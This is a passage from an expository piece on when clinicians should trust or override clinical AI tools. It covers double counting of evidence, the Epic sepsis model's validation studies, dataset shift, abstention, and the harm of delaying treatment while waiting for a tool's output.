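The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past cases. The radiologists sometimes had only the image and sometimes also had an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, none of which the AI used.

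The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions did not, on average, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. ("Accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.)

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds calculation in logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding:

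$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{LR of the AI's prediction}) + d \times \log(\text{radiologist's own odds})$$

A radiologist who perfectly combined the AI's prediction with her own reading would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would use the likelihood ratio that allows for what she had already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight, so *b* was below 1. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only have wasted some of the AI's value, but ignoring the overlap can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

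Treating an AI's estimate as independent evidence can move a clinician's own estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI, working from the same image, gives 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. A radiologist who treats it as independent of her own reading will raise her estimate to about 85%. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for shadows like this one when the condition is present, 30% is low for this image, and she should lower her estimate.

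A bedside finding should overlap less with a tool's inputs than two readings of the same X-ray overlap with each other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that when the overlap is small, even a person who ignores the overlap does better with the AI's advice than without it. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse, though a strong enough one still helps. When it is large, the person or the AI should decide alone. The theory doesn't establish how large the overlap is for any particular tool, but it suggests that an examination is most worth combining with a tool that has no access to examination findings.

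Experts can also add something when the overlap looks complete. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists looking for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, did no better overall than eight leading algorithms, but they did better than all eight on a subset of 29.6% of the cases. An average can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the clinician's reading deserves more weight.

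Agreement between clinicians and a tool can be less reassuring than it seems. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, describe a woman on a ventilator whose oxygen level falls. Her doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, consult an AI tool and keep to their plan to give an anticoagulant. They write in her record that the tool's agreement did not count as independent confirmation, because its output rested on the same information and assumptions as their own reasoning.

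### The sepsis flag and the dialysis catheter

Some findings change what a treatment would do without changing the probability of disease. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports a case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, where the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis after she arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

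When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear extra fluid. He warned that a large volume might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart did not dispute that the woman might have sepsis. If anything, the catheter made sepsis more likely, because bacteria can enter the blood through one. But it also meant that fluids could do her more harm, which raised the treatment threshold. Suppose the threshold for an ordinary patient is a 10% chance of sepsis. If failing kidneys make the harm of fluids as large as the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. A patient with a 40% chance of sepsis should then get fluids if her kidneys work, but not if they have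 failed.

Double counting is not a concern here because even a sepsis score that included the catheter would estimate only the chance of sepsis, not how well the patient could tolerate the standard treatment. The finding did not justify ignoring the flag altogether. She still needed urgent attention, and the physician changed only one part of the response.

This is Hart's account. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and Scientific American doesn't say what happened to the woman afterwards or whether the alert system had her dialysis history. Hart believed the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication, but this was not established. His objection was still good given what he knew, because he could point to the catheter and explain the danger, and anyone in the room could check it.

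### What text-based systems lose without an examination

Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients walk and how they answer questions. How much this limits a tool depends on the illness.

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave GPT-4o four simulated emergency cases, with and without the physical examination. They ran each version 1,250 times, at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The model always had the patient's main complaint, vital signs and history.

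| Condition | First diagnosis correct, with examination findings | First diagnosis correct, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending cholangitis (infected bile ducts) | 70.4–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Myxedema coma (extreme thyroid failure) | 98.4–100% | 3.3% overall |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection around the brain) | 88.8–100% | 95.0% overall |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% |
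| All four cases | 96.2% | 49.6% |

The patient with cholangitis was a confused 81-year-old woman who had been vomiting. Only the examination findings included her yellow skin and her grimace when the doctor pressed under her right ribs. Without those findings, the model never listed cholangitis among its three possible diagnoses. In the carbon monoxide case, the history was enough. The patient was a man who had a headache and was wearing extra layers to keep warm in winter. For myxedema coma, the model usually still listed the right diagnosis but ranked it second or third.

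The overall drop from 96.2% to 49.6% depends on the choice of cases, so it isn't a general estimate of how much an examination contributes. The drop was large in two cases and very small in the other two, and a different four could have produced a very different average. A newer model than GPT-4o might suggest cholangitis sooner in a confused, vomiting patient, but it still couldn't detect that her skin was yellow.

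Language models use bedside findings well once somebody has recorded them. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, the best models named the right diagnosis in 98.3% of common cases from the history and examination, before any laboratory results. MIRA also did well with examination findings that a doctor had recorded. The bedside clinician's advantage therefore comes mostly from collecting the finding, and it shrinks once the finding is in the record.

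### How far to trust the examination

Doctors who examine the same patient often disagree about what they find. Researchers measure this with kappa, which compares how often two observers agree, $p_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two doctors each hear crackles in half of their patients, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

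| Sign | Kappa between examiners |
|---|---|
| Fine crackles in the lungs | 0.68 |
| Wheezes | 0.63 |
| Coarse crackles in the lungs | 0.18 |
| Patellar tap (pressing the kneecap to detect fluid in the joint) | 0.75, 0.19 and −0.02 in three studies |

The lung figures come from *Validity of Lung Ultrasound*, a study of hospital patients with respiratory illness. Its examiners agreed poorly even on whether a chest sounded normal, with a kappa of about 0.30. They agreed much better on ultrasound images, with a kappa of 0.94 for consolidation, the patches of airless lung that pneumonia can cause. The knee figures come from the review *Clinical assessment of effusion in knee osteoarthritis*, and their spread suggests that reliability depends heavily on who is examining and how. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two doctors can make the same mistake.

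The fine crackles in the pneumonia example are thus among the more dependable lung sounds. If the doctor had heard coarse crackles instead, a colleague might well have heard something else. A likelihood ratio from a published study already reflects the errors of the doctors who took part, so only an examiner less skilled than they were should discount it further.

Two experiments with trainee doctors suggest that expectations affect the diagnosis doctors reach more than the physical findings they identify. This only partly supports medical teachers' frequent warning that doctors see what they are looking for, which would make a finding less trustworthy when it fits what the doctor already believed. Sibbald and Cavalcanti (2011), in *The biasing effect of clinical history on physical examination diagnostic accuracy*, gave 180 residents a short history before a heart examination. Residents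 whose history pointed to the wrong diagnosis made much less accurate diagnoses, but the share of physical findings that were correct, 58% on average, was similar in all the groups. In a companion study, Sibbald, Panisko and Cavalcanti found that helpful clinical context raised diagnostic accuracy from 74% to 90% without making residents any better at identifying the findings.

In both experiments, expectation affected what the residents concluded more than what they heard. A tool's output could plausibly have the same effect as a misleading history if a doctor reads it before the examination, although neither experiment tested this. A doctor who has just read "low risk" may hear the crackles clearly but attribute them to old scarring. Sibbald and Cavalcanti also found that most residents whose findings clashed with the history rejected their first idea but still got the diagnosis wrong.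 Similarly, a doctor can be right that the tool has made a mistake but have no better answer.

### From finding to decision

The simplest response to a contradiction is to examine the patient again. For crackles, this means listening in a quiet place after the patient has coughed, since loose mucus can make similar noises. If the crackles are gone, there is little reason left to override the tool. But for some signs, having the same person repeat the examination is a weak check. In one of the knee studies, examiners who repeated the patellar tap agreed with their own earlier result no more often than expected by chance.

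In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026), 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul described much the same habit. They said they would check the monitor, whose readings may also be wrong, and then reassess the patient before acting on AI advice. However, they were responding to invented scenarios, and 92.1% of them rarely or never used AI for problems on the unit. Their answers show what they consider good practice, which may differ from what they would do on a busy shift.

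Next, a colleague should examine the patient without being told what the first doctor found or what the tool recommended. Suppose both doctors are equally skilled, and each is as likely to miss real crackles as to hear crackles that aren't there. If only one hears crackles, the two reports cancel out and the probability of pneumonia returns to about 5%. If both hear them, the crackles are probably real, but they are still one sign, so the factor of 6 applies only once. Where an ultrasound machine and a trained operator are available, a scan may be more informative than having a third doctor listen to the chest.

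The clinician also needs to find out whether the tool used the sign. Sometimes the answer is obvious. Scientific American describes BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that UC Davis Health in California tried on a cancer ward. Managers told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, the nurse from the leukaemia case, pointed out that early signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, while the device tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. A nurse who notices slurred speech can be sure that the sensor did not measure it. (The hospital eventually dropped the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.)

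When a language model reads the whole record, it is harder to tell whether it has already used the sign. The doctor can search the notes for the sign and, if it is missing, add it and run the tool again. If the tool's inputs remain unknown, the estimate for the patient with crackles is a range from about 5% to 23%. Because that range includes the 10% threshold, a chest X-ray would help more than further argument about the tool.

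Confirmed crackles support giving the antibiotics only if the tool did not already use them, directly or through related signs, or if the doctor has some other reason to think it weighed them badly. Réa-Neto and Vieira go further and advise rejecting any AI output that conflicts with bedside findings. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework, and as a general rule it gives too much weight to signs like coarse crackles, on which examiners barely agree. Their advice on procedure is easier to accept. They say the clinician should form a view before consulting the AI, record any disagreement and, when the stakes are high, revisit it with the team.

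Experienced staff often report an impression less definite than a clinical sign. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he can sometimes see that a patient is doing badly when neither the laboratory results nor the monitor shows it. Such an impression may well be information that the tool lacks, but it has no known likelihood ratio. It is a good reason to examine the patient more closely or repeat the vital signs, and the clinician can then weigh any specific finding against the tool's output.

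## When the patient differs from those the tool was built on

A clinician can doubt a tool even when nothing at the bedside contradicts it. The patient may be 90 years old, pregnant or living with a transplant, while the developers used records from people who were none of these. Tools often lose accuracy in external validation, when they are tested on patients from a different place or time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for intensive-care models, most of which come from a single hospital's past records.

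Even when a tool is less accurate on average, the difference has to make an error more likely for this patient, and the clinician needs some idea of whether the score is too high or too low. A woman in late pregnancy normally has a faster pulse and a higher white cell count than other women of her age, so a sepsis score that ignores pregnancy will tend to overestimate her risk, which is a reason to doubt a flag. The same score will tend to underestimate the risk for a man who takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, because he may have sepsis without a racing pulse. His clinician therefore has reason to doubt a low score.

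### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a tool and the data the tool now receives. Let *x* be the tool's inputs for a patient, such as age and blood test results, and *y* be whether the patient has the condition.

| What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' characteristics | $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't | Developers used mostly adults under 70, and a geriatric ward adopts the tool |
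| Frequency of the condition | $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't | A tool moves from a specialist unit to a walk-in clinic |
| What the signs mean | $P(y \mid x)$ changes, and correcting for frequency doesn't restore it | Leukaemia, not infection, has raised the white cell count |

A difference in patient characteristics alone does no harm if the developers captured the relation between signs and disease correctly, but they may have had too few similar patients to do so. For example, a model made of decision trees will treat a 95-year-old like the oldest patients in its data, even if risk keeps climbing with age. A clinician often can't tell whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low, so such a difference is a better reason to order another test than to do the opposite of what the tool recommends.

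A change in what the signs mean is harder to repair, and it can happen within one building. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. White cell count and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, failed to separate septic from non-septic patients in some services. Only lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, was associated with sepsis in all nine. (Significance also depends on how many patients each service had, so the percentages may exaggerate the contrast.)

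### When the condition is rarer or more common

A change in frequency is the one case where a clinician can calculate the effect. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. The developers tested it in a unit where 20% of patients had the condition, and a clinic where 2% have it then adopts the tool. For 1,000 patients in each place:

| | Specialist unit, 20% | Clinic, 2% |
|---|---|---|
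| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 170 | 17 |
| False flags | 120 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 170/290 ≈ 59% | 17/164 ≈ 10% |
| Missed cases | 30 | 3 |
| Share of unflagged patients who have the condition | 30/710 ≈ 4% | 3/836 ≈ 0.4% |

When a tool moves from the specialist unit to the clinic, its flags become less reliable and its negative results more reliable, so a doctor there has more reason to question a flag and less reason to question a negative result. When a tool moves from the clinic to the specialist unit, its flags become more reliable, but a negative result is about twelve times as likely to be wrong.

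Even the clinic's weaker flag just clears a treatment threshold of 10%, so a low positive predictive value doesn't by itself justify an override.

When a tool reports a probability instead of a flag, the same reasoning gives a correction:

$$\text{local odds} = \text{reported odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the condition here}}{\text{odds of the condition in the developers' data}}$$

If the tool gives a probability of 60%, the odds are 1.5. The correction factor is (2/98) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.08, so the corrected odds are about 0.12, a probability of 11%. The correction works only if the condition looks the same in both places. It double-counts the difference if the hospital has already adjusted the tool to its own patients.

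### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of a tool whose accuracy varies from place to place is the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

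The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. At the study's alert cutoff, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. By these counts, a flag raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and no flag lowered it only to about 5%. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

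Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, higher than the Michigan team found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the research, attributed the gap to differences in method. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The 2021 result is therefore strong evidence that the model was of little use in Michigan, but it does little to show that Michigan's patients were the reason.

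A later comparison better isolates the effect of differences between patients because it applied one model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations of the model's first version.

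In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They compared the sites at the score threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

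| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. But the table also shows that a clinician who relies on the frequency calculation alone can wrongly discount a tool's flags where the disease is uncommon. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%, but it was 20%, higher than Michigan's, because MetroHealth's patients were simpler and set off fewer false alarms.

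One weakness of this study is that clinicians saw the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version without showing clinicians the alerts at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 on the same broad definition of sepsis.

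That figure also makes the model look better than it is, since 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor deciding about an admitted patient should keep the lower number in mind even though this hospital system trained the model on its own data, because a local patient can still be atypical.

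### What a clinician can check

A clinician can start by checking the tool's intended use. The AMA guide directs doctors to the model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits. In one of the guide's examples, a dermatologist should find out whether the developers of a skin cancer tool designed it for the scalp, hands and mucous membranes as well as ordinary skin.

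If a tool or an older bedside rule has a stated exclusion that applies to the patient, the evidence of its accuracy doesn't cover that patient, and the doctor no longer has reason to defer to it by default. The doctor then has to decide as if the tool had given no output, rather than assume the opposite of its recommendation, because a tool that developers never tested on children may still be right about a particular child. The guide treats a lack of stated exclusions as a warning sign, because no tool has been tested on every kind of patient.

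It also matters whether the tool already accounts for the difference. The second Epic model's inputs include age, diagnoses and medications, so it may already allow for leukaemia or a beta-blocker, which an old points score based on pulse and temperature can't do. Discounting the Epic model's flag because a patient has leukaemia could therefore count the leukaemia twice.

Subgroup results are more informative than exclusions because they can show whether accuracy falls and by how much, but the number of cases behind them needs checking. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC for obstetric admissions was 0.80 on one definition of sepsis and 0.04 on another, but only 1 of the 1,397 women had sepsis on either definition. Despite their narrow confidence intervals, these figures are not evidence for or against the tool's accuracy in pregnant patients.

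Local validation is the most useful check and the hardest for an individual clinician to do. A score of 30 from the second Epic model was above the 60% cutoff in Michigan and Oregon but below it at Emory and MetroHealth, so a doctor who changes jobs can't rely on their old sense of what a score means. The score also isn't a percentage risk. At Mass General Brigham, the cutoff that best balanced false alarms against missed cases was 9 out of 100.

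A doctor on a night shift can't work any of this out, so the hospital has to do it in advance and show, for each kind of ward, how many flagged patients turn out to have the condition and how many patients with the condition go unflagged. Many hospitals may need to do more than that, since more than 100 organisations were still running the first Epic model as of August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

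### Tools that flag unfamiliar patients or abstain

Software can do some of the checking itself. One method measures how far a patient is from the average of the developers' data, in units of the normal spread:

$$d^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \text{mean}_i}{\text{standard deviation}_i}\right)^2$$

Suppose the developers' patients had an average age of 55 with a standard deviation of 15, and an average blood sodium of 139 with a standard deviation of 4. A 91-year-old with a sodium of 127 is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean on age and 3 on sodium, which gives $d^2 = 5.8 + 9 = 14.8$. If the two measurements are unrelated and follow bell curves, only 1% of the developers' patients would exceed 9.2, so the software would show a warning. (Working systems also allow for measurements that rise and fall together.)

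Such a warning detects unusual inputs, not errors. If a patient's leukaemia isn't among the inputs, those inputs may look ordinary even though the white cell count leads to a wrong result. Some unusual patients are also easy to assess correctly, because they are so plainly ill that any tool would flag them.

The software can also abstain, giving no output when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the invented tool that is right in 90 cases out of 100 abstains on its 20 least certain cases, 12 of which it would have got right. It is then right in 78 of the remaining 80, or 97.5%. Abstaining benefits patients only if the clinician gets more than 12 of the other 20 right, and clinicians may find those cases hard too. A developer who reports accuracy after abstention should therefore also report how often the tool abstains and what happens to the patients it leaves out.

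Clinicians need to know that a missing score is not evidence of low risk. When Wong and colleagues evaluated the second Epic model, they followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores had proved erratic. They then had to exclude everyone who developed sepsis in that window, a group that ranged from 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30.1% in Michigan. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% in Michigan. Withholding an erratic score is still better than showing it, and a prediction might not have helped people who already met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving.

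This rule is crude because it depends on timing and one blood test, not on how unusual the patient is. A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried this with a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. They trained a decision tree on the same data to predict whether the income model was right, using equal numbers of right and wrong cases. The tree was 66% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even with more than 130,000 training records, the income model's errors were hard to predict.

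### Showing how the tool did on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues then used the tree to sort people into groups and showed users how accurate the income model had been for "similar individuals". In a clinical version, a doctor would see that the tool had been right for, say, 70% of past patients like this one, which is close to what a doctor wants to know when a patient is unusual.

The 272 participants were American adults recruited through an online service, not clinicians, and their average age was 37. They judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice rounds, each made 40 judgments, with or without help from the model, which was right in 32 of the 40.

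| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Stating overall accuracy, as most product descriptions do, barely helped.

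The experiment also tested what happens when the extra information is misleading. The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that similar-case accuracy was low in four, giving participants good reason to doubt the prediction, and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw similar-case accuracy had 45% lower odds of following the wrong advice when the figure was low, and 1.9 times the odds when it was high. For the confidence group, the corresponding odds were 39% lower and 2.8 times as high.

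In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply what appears to be the same experiment to physicians. They recommend similar-case information and call it especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The earlier results don't support so strong a claim. When the AI was confident but wrong, similar-case information made people more likely to follow its bad advice. The effect was perhaps smaller than that of a confidence figure, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

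The participants also learned after every judgment whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get such prompt feedback, so they would have fewer chances to learn when to distrust the figure. The figure is also less precise for more unusual patients, because there are fewer similar cases. If the tool was right for 9 of 10 similar patients, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. A display that shows "90%" without the number of cases would mislead doctors about unusual patients, for whom they most need the figure.

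### Patients whom the data under-represent

People usually worry that a tool will serve under-represented groups badly and that clinicians will trust it anyway. The obvious remedy is for doctors to override the tool more often for minority patients, but there is a serious objection to this. If the tool is still better than the doctors for those patients, then patients who were under-represented in the data also lose good advice.

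Whether overriding the tool helps patients from an under-represented group depends on how accurate the tool and the clinician each are for that group, which the makeup of the training data doesn't show. Suppose the tool's accuracy falls from 90% for most patients to 82% for the group. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and overrides the tool whenever they disagree makes the group slightly worse off. If the tool's accuracy falls to 75%, the same doctor makes the group better off, unless her own accuracy also falls, perhaps to 70%, because she has seen few such patients. Under-representation justifies more frequent overrides only if the tool loses more accuracy than the clinician does, or if the clinician can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

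The recent sepsis studies give the objection some support. At Mass General Brigham, 12% of encounters involved Black patients and 16% Hispanic patients. The second Epic model's AUROC was 0.92 for each group, compared with 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues also found no sign at their four sites that the model did disproportionately badly by age, sex, race or ethnicity once they considered how common sepsis was in each group. Doctors in Massachusetts had more reason to distrust the model for critically ill patients than for Black patients. The AUROC was only 0.74 for patients whom triage nurses had put in the most urgent category, and for predictions over the next eight hours it fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.76 in intensive care.

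These results can't rule out every kind of unfairness. A model that ranks patients equally well within each group may still be less well calibrated for one of them. Both studies also used a definition of sepsis that relied on clinicians having ordered tests or treatment. If doctors more often miss sepsis in one group and never treat it, those patients are counted as not having it, and a model that misses them too looks accurate. A similar problem arises when a device measures some people less accurately, as pulse oximeters can in patients with darker skin. A finding about one sepsis model is also weak evidence about a skin cancer classifier, because skin colour changes the image itself.

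Race or age alone is a poor reason to override the tool. A better reason is specific evidence that the tool would be wrong for this patient, such as a sign that looks different on dark skin or poor results in the patient's subgroup, based on enough cases. A doctor who has only a general suspicion that the data left out people like this patient can order a further test to check the tool's advice without discarding it.

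## When following the tool would delay urgent treatment

A clinician who doubts a tool can usually order another test or ask a colleague, but a patient who is getting worse may not have time for either. Even when the tool is right, the time lost by using it can harm the patient more than its answer helps.

Tools cause delay in three ways. A doctor may have to wait for an output, often because the software needs a blood result that the laboratory hasn't finished. A tool may produce its output at once but recommend waiting, or rate the patient as low urgency, which means a longer wait in the queue. Or an alert may block an order until someone clears it. A doctor waiting for an output knows about the delay, but the other two kinds are easier to miss. A patient rated as low urgency just looks like someone whose turn hasn't come, and a blocked order can go unfilled for days if everyone assumes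 somebody else has dealt with it.

### What waiting costs and what it saves

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and can give antibiotics now or wait *T* hours for a tool's output. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *d* the harm that each hour of delay does to a patient who has it, *h* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't, and *s* the share of needless treatment that the tool would avert. If the tool never clears a patient who has sepsis, then on average

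$$\text{waiting costs } p \times d \times T \quad \text{and saves } (1-p) \times h \times s$$

Say that each hour of delay adds 1 percentage point to a septic patient's risk of death, needless antibiotics do as much harm as 0.5 points, the output takes an hour and a half, and the tool would avert 80% of needless treatment. (The numbers are invented.)

| Probability of sepsis | Cost of waiting | Saving from waiting | Better choice |
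|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Treat now |
| 10% | 0.10 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 | Wait |

The two sides balance at a probability of *hs*/(*dT* + *hs*), or about 21%. This is the threshold for treating before the tool's result is available, which is different from the threshold for treating at all. The same calculation gives the longest acceptable wait, which is 36 minutes for the patient at 40% and 3.6 hours for the patient at 10%. A doctor could set such a limit when she sends the blood test, and treat if the result hasn't arrived by then.

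The assumption that the tool misses nobody is generous. Epic's first sepsis model missed 67% of hospital stays with sepsis in Michigan. If a tool with that miss rate were used on a patient with a 10% chance of sepsis, and missed sepsis went untreated for another six hours, the misses would add 0.10 × 0.67 × 6, or about 0.40, to the expected harm of waiting. The total harm would be 0.55 against a benefit of 0.36, so waiting for that tool would be a mistake.

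Waiting might also allow a better choice of drug, which the formula leaves out. According to the review *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*, roughly 20–40% of patients with sepsis receive an inappropriate antimicrobial at first. A tool that identified the likely bacterium could therefore be useful even when the doctor is certain of sepsis, but only if it is quick. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, note that a probability score rarely changes the first choice of antibiotic if it arrives after broad-spectrum treatment has begun. A late score may still help doctors decide whether to narrow or stop the treatment.

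### How much harm an hour does

The result depends heavily on *d*, which is hard to measure. If an hour's delay added only 0.3 points to the risk of death, waiting would raise the risk for the patient at 40% by just 0.18 points, and the doctor should wait.

For sepsis, most of the evidence comes from past records. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency patients treated between 1998 and 2022. Of those who got antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. But after the researchers adjusted for severity and other differences, the hazard of death was only 6.4% lower in the early group. At these death rates, that is very roughly 2 percentage points, far less than the raw gap of 11.5. The risk rose more noticeably after about three hours, so a single figure for harm per hour is a simplification.

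Adjustment can't remove every difference between patients treated early and late. Doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, which makes early treatment look less effective than it is. Some patients treated late had confusing symptoms or a second illness, which exaggerates the harm of delay. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of children with sepsis, acknowledges that such confounding may explain its results for children treated in under 30 minutes and for those treated after five and a half hours.

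Results also conflict for neutropenic fever, a fever in someone with too few infection-fighting white cells. The review *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* describes a study of 1,001 admissions that found no significant link between antibiotic timing and death at any cutoff from one to four hours. In another study, of 3,219 patients, the odds of death were 57% higher with a delay of three to six hours than with treatment within two hours. With a delay of six to 24 hours, the odds were 37% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. If delay alone explained these results, the odds should have been higher after the longer delay.

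The current *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, from the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), follow much the same logic as the sum. They recommend antimicrobials immediately, ideally within an hour, if the patient has shock or if sepsis is probable. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, with treatment within three hours if the concern persists. A tool that takes 90 minutes could fit within the three-hour limit but not the one-hour limit. SCCM rates the certainty of the evidence for the one-hour recommendations as very low, so a doctor who misses that target by a few minutes to get a useful result has not clearly harmed the patient.

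The evidence is better for stroke. In *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (2014), Emberson, Lees and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves the clot blocking an artery in the brain. Among patients treated within three hours, 33% recovered with little or no disability, against 23% of the control group. Between three and four and a half hours, the figures were 35% and 30%, so the benefit had halved. After that they were 33% and 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the trials randomised the drug and not the delay, and the lower recovery rate in the earliest control group suggests that people who arrived early had worse strokes to begin with.

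A tool can also save time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, split the delay in sepsis care into the time before doctors ordered treatment and the time between the order and the treatment. Both were associated with death in hospital. If an alert leads a doctor to suspect sepsis an hour sooner, that hour offsets some of the time its later steps take, so a fair comparison measures the delay from the patient's arrival.

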